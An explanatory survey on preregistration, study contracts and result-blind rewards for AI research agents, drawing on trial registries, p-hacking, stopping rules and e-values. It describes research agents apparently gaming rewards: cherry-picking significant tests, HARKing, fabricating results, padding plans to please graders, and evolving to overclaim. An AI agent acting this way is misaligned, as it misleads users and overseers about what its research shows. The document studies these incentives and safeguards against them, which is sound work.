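# Preregistration and result-blind rewards for AI research agents

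## How research agents are rewarded, and what preregistration is

Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses, analysis plan and stopping rule (the condition for ending data collection) in a timestamped document before anyone can see the results. Medical researchers and psychologists adopted it because scientists who need striking findings tend to look for them selectively. Some journals go further and accept a paper based on its plan, before the data exist, so that the results cannot affect the decision to publish.

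The same problem now arises for research agents, which are AI systems, usually language models with tools, that plan experiments, run them and report the findings. Developers score these systems, and if impressive findings earn higher scores, an agent has an incentive to try many analyses and report the one that worked, or to make up a result. One proposed remedy is to require agents to follow a plan. Another is a result-blind reward, which depends on the study's design and on whether the agent carried it out and reported it faithfully, not on how the result came out.

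### From question to report

*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), defines an autonomous research agent as a system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. Some systems cover every stage, including The AI Scientist, which Yamada, Lange and colleagues built at the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities and describe in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). A user names a subfield of machine learning, and the system builds an archive of hypotheses, each with a rationale and an experimental plan, and discards those too close to existing papers. It then writes code and runs experiments in four stages: a first working version, the tuning of settings, the main experiments, and ablations (runs that remove one component at a time to measure its contribution). In each experimental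 stage it tries many variants in a branching search, then starts the next stage from the best one. Finally, it writes a conference-style paper from its notes and plots, and a separate language-model reviewer grades it.

Yamada and colleagues submitted three such papers to a 2025 workshop whose reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI, but not which. One received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold. It reported a negative result, which suited the workshop's focus on ideas that had not worked. The system kept the best branch at each stage of experimentation, and the researchers picked the most promising outputs by hand along the way, so someone who reads only the finished paper sees just one of the paths the work took.

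### Training, selection and compute

"Reward" here means any score or credit that shapes the agent. The most familiar form is a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a grader scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *VeriGraph* (2026), a project on data-analysis agents, uses a language model as the grader on open-ended research tasks because these have no reference answer. The grader gives a whole-number score from 0 to 3 for relevance, analytical depth and logical soundness, and the outcome reward is that score divided by three.

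In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans without running any experiments. Another language model extracted a research goal from each of several thousand published papers, along with ten requirements that a sound plan should meet. A frozen copy of the original model was given the requirements and graded the plans of the model in training. The main part of the reward was the fraction of requirements that a plan met without breaking any of seven general guidelines, such as avoiding overlooked flaws. Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals. In early runs, plans grew much longer because longer plans address more requirements and language-model judges tend to give longer answers higher scores, so the researchers had to impose a strict length limit.

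A developer can also select between agents without changing any weights. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) describes this selection as a loop with three parts: an operator that varies the agent (its prompt, tools, planning or memory), an environment that evaluates each version, and a rule that decides which version to keep. *PrimeScientist* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly modifies its own program and tests the variants. If the evaluation favours overclaiming, versions that overclaim survive, even if none of them intends to overclaim.

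Compute, the processing that experiments use, can also be a reward. Yu and colleagues' own system keeps a tree of research plans and divides a fixed budget of tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) among them. At each fork in the tree, a branch that already has results gets the next attempt with a probability proportional to Q^α, where Q is the branch's average score and α is one divided by the fraction of the budget left, up to a maximum of 10. When the whole budget is left, α is 1, so a branch averaging 0.8 is twice as likely to get the next attempt as one averaging 0.4. When a quarter is left, α is 4, and the better branch is 16 times as likely to get it. The whole run is scored by its best attempt. On 12 AI research tasks, this method raised the average reward by 10.3% over a simpler loop, with about half as many attempts.

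That rule makes sense when the user wants the best program and does not care how many failed ones came before it. But if the question is whether a treatment works, and the score is the size of the effect, the rule directs the budget to whichever analyses happened to come out positive. Compute can also be allocated independently of results. In *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for agents that train and evaluate other models, the experimenter fixes the agent's total budget at the start, and the system deducts every call from it until it runs out.

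### Why research has no test suite

All of these rewards need a score, and some kinds of work can be scored reliably. A test suite runs a program and shows which cases fail, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a mathematical argument. Ding and colleagues observe that the clearest audited successes of language models come from settings like these, where an automatic checker determines what counts as success. Empirical claims have no such checker. A study of a new training method is meant to find out whether it beats the old one beyond the handful of runs that the agent made, so there is no known answer to check the claim against. Waks and Glocker write that the reward developers want is "the science got better", but "there is nothing to call", because no program takes in a study and returns its worth.

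Developers use substitutes instead, which Waks and Glocker sort into four families. Task completion shows that the agent finished, but an agent can also finish a study with a flawed comparison group. The presence of files shows that logs, figures and results exist, but not that they support the claim. Software tests show that the code meets its specification, but a correctly coded accuracy measure passes its test even when the agent runs it on the wrong portion of the data. The fourth substitute is a language model's grade of the write-up, which is the part of a study that an agent controls most directly and easily. Waks and Glocker describe these weaknesses but did not test whether agents under optimisation pressure exploit them.

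Only the language-model judge is meant to assess scientific merit as a whole, so its accuracy is especially important. Yamada and colleagues compared their automated reviewer with real conference decisions. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones) was 69% for papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% for papers from 2025, compared with 66% for human reviewers in an earlier consistency experiment. Despite this similar accuracy, the automated reviewer would have accepted many more of the papers that the conference rejected, 45% in the older set and 52% in the newer one, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. A reward based on this judge would therefore be too high for many weak papers.

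Other judges are similarly lenient. In an experiment in *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), a language-model auditor rounded its overall score up just enough to clear the acceptance threshold in 17 of 23 cases. It also recognised one kind of planted flaw as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but did not lower the matching score as far as the rubric prescribed. Human experts can check such grades. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, researchers gave each original paper's author three anonymised AI-written follow-ups in random order and compared the author's judgments with the automated ones. But this takes a scientist's time for every paper, so it can't provide the signal for thousands of training attempts.

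Outsiders also can't easily make up for a weak score by inspecting the work themselves. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues audited, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Without a trace, a reader cannot tell how many attempts it took to get the reported result.

### How a search turns up findings that are not there

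A null result is one that does not show the effect the hypothesis predicted. To decide whether a result shows an effect, researchers in many fields calculate a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as theirs if there were no effect. They call the result statistically significant if the p-value is below a threshold, by convention 5%. A false positive is a statistically significant result when no effect exists. If there is no effect, a single planned test has a 5% chance of producing a false positive.

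A study can also miss a real effect. Its power is the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. A study with 80% power misses such an effect one time in five, while one with 20% power misses it four times in five. A null result from the second study is very weak evidence against the effect, because that result was 95% likely if there was no effect and still 80% likely if there was one.

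Now suppose that an agent tests 20 hypotheses, all of them false, in 20 independent tests at the 5% level. Each test has a 0.95 probability of correctly coming out null. The probability that all 20 do so is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The probability of at least one "finding" is therefore

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

If the agent reports a significant test and leaves out the rest, it hasn't made up any numbers, but the reader sees a test that seems to carry a 5% risk of error when the full set of 20 had a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. To correct for this, the reader needs to know how many tests the agent ran. With 20 tests, for example, requiring a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, brings the overall risk back to just under 5%.

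P-hacking is the version of this that happens within a single study. A researcher tries several analyses and reports the one that reaches significance. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated four practices common among psychologists, using data that contained no effect. The simulated researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add ten observations per group if the first test wasn't significant, control for gender, or drop one of three conditions. Each practice alone raised the false-positive rate from 5% to between 7.7% and 12.6%, and all four together raised it to 61%. Repeated testing could also raise the rate on its own. A researcher who started with 10 observations per group, tested again each time one more was added to every group, and stopped at significance or at 50 per group found an effect 22% of the time.

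The same team also ran a real experiment with 20 students. Those who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard another song (p = 0.040). According to Simmons and colleagues, such behaviour takes only an ambiguous choice and a wish for a significant result, not malice.

HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known, often follows. The researcher presents a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first. In the 20-test example, the agent would write its introduction around the one significant hypothesis, as though it had planned to test only that one.

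*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) discusses studies in which language models are the experimental subjects. Running such a study in another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas studies with human participants require recruitment, payment and ethical oversight. Vaccaro ran one experiment on anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate, in 2,430 specifications. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion by choosing which specification to report. An agent that does its research on a computer can also make each attempt quickly and at little cost.

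### Trial registries, preregistration and Registered Reports

Medicine adopted registration first, out of concern that some studies were never published. Fernández-González (2023) recounts in *Registering transparency* that Thomas Chalmers proposed a registry for all fields of medicine in a 1977 letter. In 1986 John Simes compared a pooled analysis of published trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer with one of registered trials. The two analyses led to different conclusions, and Simes called for an international registry. The US Congress required a public registry in 1997, partly so that seriously ill patients could find trials of experimental drugs, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened on February 29, 2000, according to the site's *History, Policies, and Laws*.

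Registration stayed largely voluntary until a scandal in June 2004, when New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had withheld negative findings about the antidepressant Paxil in children. That September the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial that began enrolment after July 1, 2005 only if the investigators had registered it by the time enrolment started. ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration* required the public record to include the hypothesis, the primary and secondary outcome measures and the target number of subjects. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guidance on reporting randomised trials, treats registration before any participant is assigned as a minimum.

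Psychologists took up the idea in the 2010s to address a different problem, the flexible analysis that Simmons and colleagues had simulated. The first preregistered studies appeared on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, in 2012. In December 2015, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn launched AsPredicted, a website where researchers answer eight questions, such as how they will define outliers and what will determine the sample size, and receive a timestamped page of their answers (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2018). Researchers who preregister this way can still explore their data or change their plans, but readers can see which analyses were planned in advance. Repositories do not vet the science, however, and Binney, Smith and colleagues (2025) warn in *Practical routes to preregistration* against treating a preregistration as a sign of a good study.

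Registered Reports deal with the journal's side of the problem. Authors submit their introduction, methods and analysis plan before they run the study. Reviewers judge the question and the rigour of the methods, and can still fix the design. If the plan passes, the journal commits to publishing the outcome whatever it is, which *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* (Henderson and Chambers, 2022) calls "in-principle acceptance". *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) documents a prototype that the parapsychologist Martin Johnson started in the mid-1970s at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*. The modern format dates from 2013, when, according to *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026), *Cortex* became the first psychology journal to accept such papers. *Individual integrity and public morality in scientific publishing* credits the format's later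 spread to Chris Chambers's determination. By 2022 more than 300 journals offered it.

### Commitment and result-blindness

People discussing these reforms often conflate commitment, which means that the plan cannot change unnoticed, with result-blindness, which means that the reward does not depend on the result. A Registered Report has both, so it is easy to assume that one always comes with the other.

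Registering a clinical trial commits the sponsor to a hypothesis and outcome measures by putting them on a public record, which anyone can later compare with the published paper. But registration doesn't reward anyone for a null result. Journals may still prefer positive trials, and a company still profits from them. Ross and colleagues found low rates of publication even among registered trials (*Trial Publication after Registration in ClinicalTrials.Gov*). Binney and colleagues accordingly rate ordinary preregistration low on controlling publication bias and Registered Reports high.

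Goel and colleagues' training method is result-blind. The grader scores a research plan for which no results exist, so results cannot affect the reward. But the method does not commit anyone to the plan, and whoever carried it out could switch the outcome measure halfway through. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* discusses a similar practice in human science, peer review that withholds the results from reviewers. These reviewers cannot favour a positive finding, but the study is already over, and the researchers may have tried a dozen analyses before choosing the one in the methods section.

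Locking an agent's plan makes certain kinds of cheating visible, but the agent still gains from a positive result. A result-blind reward removes that gain but lets the agent change its plan along the way. Proposals for agents combine the two approaches to different degrees. The "study contracts" of Waks and Glocker, for example, focus on commitment to a plan.

There are four views on what to do. The first is that an agent should fix its hypotheses, analysis and stopping rule before it runs anything. The second is that developers should reward good design and honest execution, whatever the result. The third is that they should reward an agent for predicting its own results accurately. The fourth is that they should let it search freely and put the effort into checking its findings afterwards. The disagreement depends on five questions: what preregistration and Registered Reports have done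 in human science; whether frozen plans stop agents from reporting false findings, and with what drawbacks; whether an agent still gains by fabricating when its reward doesn't depend on the result; how to avoid rewarding easy null results; and whether result-blind rewards can teach an agent which hypotheses to test.

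## The view that agents should fix their plan before running anything

People who want agents to commit to a plan in advance argue mainly that extra attempts are easy to make. That matters most when there is also a lot to adjust. A machine learning researcher can easily rerun a benchmark, but everyone uses the same test set and the same measure of accuracy. Vaccaro points out that in experiments on AI agents, the researcher can also change the model, the prompt, the settings, the scoring and the statistical test.

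In 2023 the economist John Horton and colleagues wrote that if an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, it is hard to see what preregistration would add. Vaccaro replies that expense used to discourage people from searching through specifications, and that something else must now do so. Meta-analysis, the pooling of published studies, is a precedent, since redoing one costs very little and researchers now widely register their inclusion criteria and outcomes beforehand in a database called PROSPERO.

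Registration has also become easier. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) attributes the slow spread of preregistration outside medicine to the extra work it makes for research teams. A developer can build the step into an agent's software as one automated call, so the agent registers every time unless someone deliberately skips it.

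### What goes into the plan

Vaccaro's proposal covers experiments in which AI agents are the participants, such as the anchoring study with 2,430 specifications. Before collecting data, the researcher fills in a template with the exact model version, its settings, the limits on tokens and retries, and the full text of every prompt, because small changes of wording can shift a model's behaviour. The template also records the main outcome, the statistical test, the rule for interpreting it, and how refused or garbled answers will be handled, since the conclusion can depend on whether those answers are counted. Researchers who want to know whether a finding holds across several models must list every model beforehand and report the results for each, because three favourable results are much weaker evidence if they were picked from six than if only three models were planned and all three were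 reported.

A researcher could still try different versions first and register the one that worked best afterwards. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a history of pilot tests, with the number of prompts and models tried, and a signed statement that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie on the form, but expects a dated record to make lying riskier.

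Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, argue that ordinary preregistration does not close this loophole. Preregistration protects a study with human participants because the data do not exist yet, whereas anyone can run a released language model at any time. They propose registering the whole procedure and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested this on two tasks in which the true effect was zero, one of which was estimating how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next model released in 73.9% of cases in one task and 72.7% in the other. In a preregistered test of the protocol, six of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the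 previous model did not produce one on the new model.

Roughly a quarter of the false effects survived the change of model, and the researcher has to wait for a release. A research agent that analyses an existing dataset poses the same problem, because it can look at the data before registering its plan unless someone controls its access.

Bisht and colleagues instead consider studies in which AI systems do natural science themselves. They want a central, machine-readable registry where an agent must enter each hypothesis before it starts any simulation or automated laboratory test. They worry that agents running such tests at scale could produce confirmations faster than peer reviewers can assess them.

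They also want to train future systems on the record. Journals publish few failures, so a model trained on the literature learns little about what does not work. They cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses predicted the right conditions for making new compounds better than experienced chemists. The registry could also show which ideas agents keep repeating. In their own experiment, 12 models read papers on materials science and proposed follow-up hypotheses. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and using ten different models raised that number only to 3.6.

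Bisht and colleagues admit that getting everyone to agree on a central registry and comply with it would be difficult. A hypothesis is also only part of a plan, and an agent that registers its hypothesis but not its analysis can still p-hack.

### A study contract, step by step

Waks and Glocker aim to address that remaining freedom with study contracts. These are for computational research, where the whole study consists of code, jobs and files that a program can check. A contract has eight parts. For example, suppose an agent plans to test whether a new training method makes an image classifier more accurate than the old method does.

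| Part | What it fixes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The question and the broadest claim allowed | Is the new method more accurate on this benchmark? |
| Data | The dataset, its version and how it is split | Version 2, with fixed training and test images |
| Arms | The conditions under comparison | Old and new method, with equal training budgets |
| Metrics | The measures and decision rules | Test accuracy, and the gain that counts as an improvement |
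| Expected runs | Every job that should take place | 24 jobs: two methods, 12 random seeds each |
| Evidence obligations | The evidence that each claim needs | An accuracy file for every completed job |
| Approvals | Who has authority, and what they have approved | A named supervisor's approval of this version |
| Adaptation policy | The changes that the agent may make along the way | Up to two retries of a crashed job |

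The agent can draft all of this, but a person has to approve it through an authenticated channel that the agent cannot use. A "yes" in the chat window does not count. Waiving a requirement, using data and releasing the report need the same approval. Waks and Glocker audited 14 unauthorised actions of this kind. Their system refused 11, and the audit did not reach the other three.

Approval then starts a chain of hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the string. The chain links the approved specification to the compiler (the program that turns the specification into runnable jobs), then to the instructions for each run, and then to the recorded observations. If the agent changes the seeds after approval, the hashes no longer match and the approval lapses.

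The contract has to specify which changes matter, because harmless edits and scientific ones often go through the same configuration file. Changing a folder name is harmless, but changing the batch size, the number of examples a model processes at once, can affect how well the model learns, even though it looks like an engineering decision. Hashes can show whether someone has altered a record, but not whether the compiler translated the plan correctly or whether the observations were genuine to begin with. Waks and Glocker assume that the agent cannot change how observations are collected.

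The list of expected runs helps expose failures. Suppose that 20 of the 24 jobs finish, and that the four missing ones all used the new method and crashed because training became unstable. Averaging only the finished jobs would make the new method look better than it is, and a reader who saw only those 20 results might not notice the problem. Under the contract, the agent must account for all 24 jobs. A retry counts as another attempt at the same job, so the agent cannot replace a failure with a fresh success. The analysis treats missing runs according to rules the agent fixed beforehand, which need not mean dividing every total by 24.

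Finally, the system compares the claim with the evidence. A study without data from a second site may still support a claim about the benchmark, but the contract would block the claim that the method works across sites.

### Faults that a reviewer cannot see

Waks and Glocker argue on logical grounds that a reviewer needs the contract. Two studies could have identical finished files, with the same results file missing from both. If only the first study's contract requires that file, the first study is inadmissible and the second is fine. No reviewer, however capable, could tell them apart from the output alone.

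They also ran a small diagnostic on eight pairs of study packages, each with a sound version and a copy containing one planted fault. A checker program given the approved contract and the executed study blocked all eight faulty copies and none of the sound ones. Eighteen language models then judged each package without the contract, and flagged a fault in 104 of 144 reviews of faulty packages. In the other 40 reviews, they abstained 32 times and failed to return a usable answer eight times, so they never declared a faulty package clean.

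The models were good at catching contradictions within a package, such as a file whose hash differed from the recorded one. Six faults were of this kind, and 16 to 18 of the 18 models caught each, for a total of 101 out of 108. The models caught the other two faults, both omissions, only 3 times out of 36. Two models noticed that a description of how the data had been split was missing, and one noticed that a required metrics file was missing. The models also had trouble clearing sound packages, declaring them clean in only 74 of 144 reviews and abstaining in 63.

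Waks and Glocker warn that the comparison was unfair. The checker had the contract and a rule written for the particular fault, while the judges had neither and were instructed to abstain if the package held too little information. Nobody has yet run a comparison that gives both the same facts. The researchers also invented the eight faults themselves. The pattern fits the argument about identical files, but it doesn't show that a rule-based checker reviews better than a language model that can read the contract.

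Fixing a plan in advance also doesn't show whether the measurements are faulty. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) compared AI critics from two companies on how well their tests caught planted software bugs. Otterson froze the hypotheses and success criteria before paying for any runs, and software enforced the freeze. An early analysis still found an enormous difference between the critics (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶). Almost all of it came from an output limit that had cut off the wordier model's replies. An adversarial review of the completed analysis found the error, and the corrected comparison was null.

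### When to stop looking

A plan also needs a stopping rule, which is easy to leave out because an early look at the data seems harmless. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials. The organisers of 33 trials had analysed the results while the trial was still running, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about early stopping had no rule for it.

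Suppose two treatments are equally good, and a researcher tests for a difference at equally spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 5%. Pocock calculated how often this produces a false positive, and how strict each test must be to keep the overall risk at 5%.

| Number of looks | False positives if each look uses 5% | Threshold per look for 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
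| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

Five independent tests would give a false positive rate of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The rate for five looks is lower because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results are correlated. But it keeps rising with more looks, reaching 53% after a thousand, and with unlimited looks a false positive is certain. An agent that can always add another run can therefore eventually get a significant result for any hypothesis.

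Pocock illustrated the correction with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the last of five looks, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The p-value was below 0.05 but above the corrected threshold of 0.0158. A researcher who ignored the first four looks would have announced a difference, while Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

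This correction works only if the researcher chooses the number of looks in advance. Later methods relax that requirement. According to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, trial statisticians can specify a "spending function", which sets how much of the 5% they may use as data accumulate. They can then change the number and timing of the looks during the trial.

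### Tests that allow continuous looking

An agent may want to check its results after every run. Statisticians have developed tests for this case based on e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number computed from the data, and its average is at most 1 if there is no effect. As *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains, a researcher can multiply successive e-values and reject the null hypothesis as soon as the product reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false-positive rate. The actual rate stays at or below α even if nobody chose the stopping time in advance.

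It helps to think of a bet. Suppose that a new method is no better than the old one, so that each wins half of their head-to-head comparisons. Start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.4 whenever the new method wins, and by 0.6 whenever it loses. The average multiplier is

0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1,

so the bet is fair and the score has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the agent keeps playing. If the new method really is better, the score tends to climb. Nine straight wins bring it to 20.7, which is enough to stop at the 5% level. With one loss along the way, the method needs 11 wins.

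*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, notes that tests correcting for repeated looks at the data have less power, so they need more data to find the same effect. In its simulation of 100 looks without correction, 37.6% of studies ended in a false positive.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built these tests into a research agent called POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper. One language-model agent takes a broad hypothesis and designs a test of something that should be true if the hypothesis is. A second agent writes the code, runs the test and returns a p-value p. The system converts it into an e-value with the formula

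e = κ × p^(κ−1),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. It multiplies the e-values together and stops when the product reaches 1/α or the budget runs out.

In one example, the hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The figures imply a κ of one half, which makes each e-value 1/(2√p). The first test, for physical interactions between proteins, gave p = 1, so the product of the e-values fell to 0.5. The second found that the gene's activity correlated with that of related genes (p = 0.0088), which raised the product to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth, on rare genetic variants, gave p = 0.00047 and raised the product to 30.78, well above the threshold of 10 for a 10% false-positive rate. The three reported p-values alone would give twice that, so the third test seems to have been treated as if its p-value were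 1.

POPPER chooses each test based on earlier results instead of writing a complete plan at the start. But the agent that designs the tests sees only the names and descriptions of the data columns, so it cannot look at the data values before committing to a test.

To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the data so that no hypothesis was true. At a nominal rate of 10%, POPPER wrongly accepted 10.3% of hypotheses on a benchmark drawn from published research and 8.2% and 8.5% on two sets of gene hypotheses. On the unshuffled data, it detected 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses. When the researchers combined the p-values with Fisher's method, an older technique that does not allow for optional stopping, false positives rose to between 17% and 31%. Nine human experts who worked on one of the gene sets performed about as well as POPPER but took almost ten times as long.

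The mathematical guarantee holds only if each p-value is valid and each test is relevant to the hypothesis. POPPER relies on language models for both. When Huang and colleagues removed the component that screens out irrelevant tests, the false-positive rate on the gene hypotheses rose to 30% or more. When they ran the full system with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, the rate reached 78% on one set. Misread p-values were the most common cause of failure.

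E-values also don't solve the problem of testing many hypotheses. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) points out that they deal with repeated looks over time but not with searching in many places. Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, simulated a loop that proposes changes to a model one at a time and adopts each one that passes an e-value test. None of the changes was a real improvement, but with a fixed threshold the loop had a 99.9% chance of adopting at least one within 500 attempts. The threshold has to rise with the number of candidates. If an agent plans 20 tests and divides a 5% risk of a false positive equally among them, each test needs an e-value of 400 instead of the 20 required for a single test.

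### Plans that leave room to adapt

Critics object that a fixed plan takes away much of what makes an agent useful. If a method fails in the first hour, a good researcher changes course instead of spending the next week completing the schedule. Waks and Glocker answer that developers should "freeze the adaptation policy, not the trajectory". The policy states which decisions the agent may base on its results, which options it may search, when it must stop, how the list of expected runs may grow or shrink, and which changes need fresh approval.

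In the classifier example, the policy might let the agent drop a learning rate after three unstable runs, or add up to 12 seeds if the results are too noisy. It would not cover switching from accuracy to another measure. To make that switch, the agent could ask for an amendment, or treat the work as exploratory and make a weaker claim.

Vaccaro's template has a similar provision for staged studies. A researcher might write in advance that the prompts will get 500 more tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and that harder questions will replace the easy ones if it is above 90%. Brain Researcher, an agent platform for brain imaging described in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), also works within such limits. The record for each stretch of work lists the permitted analyses, the maximum number of review cycles (three in the published example), and the conditions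 for stopping or calling in a human.

Another of Guo's simulations supports the idea that adapting is safe if the agent tests its final choice on new data. Again, no candidate was a real improvement. When the agent chose a candidate before seeing the test data, a useless one passed in 0.052% of 100,000 trials. When it used the test data to pick the best of 64 variants and then tested the winner on the same data, 3.8% passed, about 73 times the first rate. When it picked the winner in the same way but tested it on fresh data, the rate fell to 0.063%. However, fresh data cost money, and in some fields none are available.

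Waks and Glocker have not yet built most of their adaptation policy. Their system can control which attempts an agent may make and when it may retry, but users must switch this feature on, and it has been run in only one integration test. The parts that would handle early stopping, results that arrive out of order, and studies spread over several computing systems are specified but not built. An agent working under one of these contracts could therefore write "stop when the e-value reaches 20" into its plan, but the system could not yet enforce that rule. The step that holds back unsupported claims exists as a prototype and doesn't yet block reports in ordinary use.

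## The view that agents should be paid for the design, whatever the result

Supporters of result-blind rewards want to remove the agent's reason to chase positive results, which preregistration alone leaves in place. If a null result earns the same reward as a positive one, the agent gains nothing by inventing a positive one. It can also ask hard questions without risking its reward. When the reward depends on success, the agent's best strategy is to test hypotheses that are almost certainly true, and such tests reveal very little.

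### The reward as a sum

It helps to write the reward as a sum of four parts:

reward = a × plan + b × execution + c × report + d × result

Each part is a score from 0 to 1. The plan score covers the question and the design, the execution score measures how faithfully the agent carried out the plan, and the report score measures how completely it disclosed what it did. The result score is 1 for a positive finding and 0 for a null one. The letters are weights, and a result-blind reward sets d, the weight on the result score, to zero.

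If the weights are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and the agent gets full marks on the first three parts, it earns 1.0 for a positive result and 0.7 for a null one. That difference affects its choices at every stage.

| Stage | What the agent could do | Gain if d = 0.3 | Gain if d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Test a hypothesis with a 90% chance of a positive result instead of one with a 10% chance | 0.24 | 0 |
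| Execution | Run 20 tests where no effect exists, instead of one | 0.18 | 0 |
| Reporting | Invent a positive result | 0.30 | 0 |

The second row uses the 64% chance that 20 such tests produce at least one false positive, compared with 5% for a single test. The table leaves out the penalty for getting caught, which would lower the execution and report scores. Once d is zero, any risk of a penalty means that these kinds of dishonesty lower the agent's expected reward.

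Even when the reward ignores results, an agent could save itself work by making up data for an experiment it never ran. Equal rewards also give the agent no reason to prefer hard questions to easy ones, so only the plan score can steer it towards important questions and away from easy null results. The developer can't learn from the reward which hypotheses were promising. Results can also still affect the other three scores if a grader who has seen a striking finding judges the design more kindly.

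### Paying at approval and paying on delivery

A developer can reward the agent when a grader approves the plan or when the agent delivers the finished study. Rewarding at approval guarantees result-blindness, because no results exist yet. But nobody can grade work that hasn't happened, so b and c are also zero, and an agent that has already received its whole reward has no incentive to follow the plan. Rewarding on delivery lets the grader check the execution and the report, but the developer then has to keep the finding from influencing the grade, either by hiding it from the grader or by using a program that only compares the planned runs with the actual ones. Registered Reports combine the two, since the journal commits to publishing when it approves the plan, but researchers must still carry out the plan to get their paper published.

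*MONA* (2025), a method for training agents on tasks with many steps, is a precedent for rewarding agents at approval. An overseer estimates how much each action will help with the rest of the task. Training uses only that estimate and any immediate reward, not later outcomes. The agent has no incentive to learn a strategy that the overseer can't understand, because such a strategy earns no extra approval.

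Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, studies a related problem in economics, in which a firm hires a scientist to develop a drug. The firm can verify a final success, such as a trial that shows the drug works, but only the scientist sees promising findings along the way. These findings make the scientist more willing to continue, so the firm would like to offer a smaller bonus after hearing about them, but then the scientist would keep them quiet. Li proves that the firm can do no better than announce in advance a schedule of success bonuses that depend on time and not on reported findings. Similarly, the US National Institutes of Health generally sets the amount for each year of a grant at the start, and uses the annual progress reports to decide whether funding should continue.

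Li's result supports ignoring findings that only the agent can see, but not ignoring results altogether, because the scientist in the model gets a bonus only for a success that the firm can verify. The argument for a fully result-blind reward is therefore strongest where it is hard to check whether a positive finding is true.

### Research City

In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) describe a funding system that pays agents at approval. Their Canadian company, Transformer Lab, runs it under the name Research City. The only scarce resource is credit, which buys compute. A human "mayor" controls the supply of credit and decides which topics to open for funding, but doesn't assign work.

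The mayor first sends some or all of the city's labs a call that states a topic, a budget and a time horizon. The labs' principal investigators are long-lived agents, each with its own record and tolerance for risk. Each decides independently whether to submit a proposal, and any that decline file a written argument against doing the work. Three AI judges then score every proposal separately. One judges whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth the resources it would use, and the third whether the risk is worth taking. The top-ranked proposals receive grants of compute until the call's budget runs out. A principal investigator that wins a grant directs roughly a hundred agents, which carry out the project.

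Some principal investigators are skeptics, who propose replications of the city's own findings and attempts to refute them. They compete for the same credit as everyone else and never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. The panel decides whether to fund each test before anyone knows the result, so refuting a claim earns as much credit as confirming it.

About ten thousand agents have done research in the city. The labs have submitted roughly 150 proposals, and a few tens of these became projects. On average, the method and value judges scored the same proposals within a point of each other on a 100-point scale, while the boldness judge scored them about twelve points lower. Asaria and colleagues don't know whether bold proposals are scarce or the judge is too harsh, and suggest rescoring the same proposals with a modified judge to find out. If the panel adds up the scores,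 a harsh judge changes the ranking only by lowering some proposals' scores more than others'.

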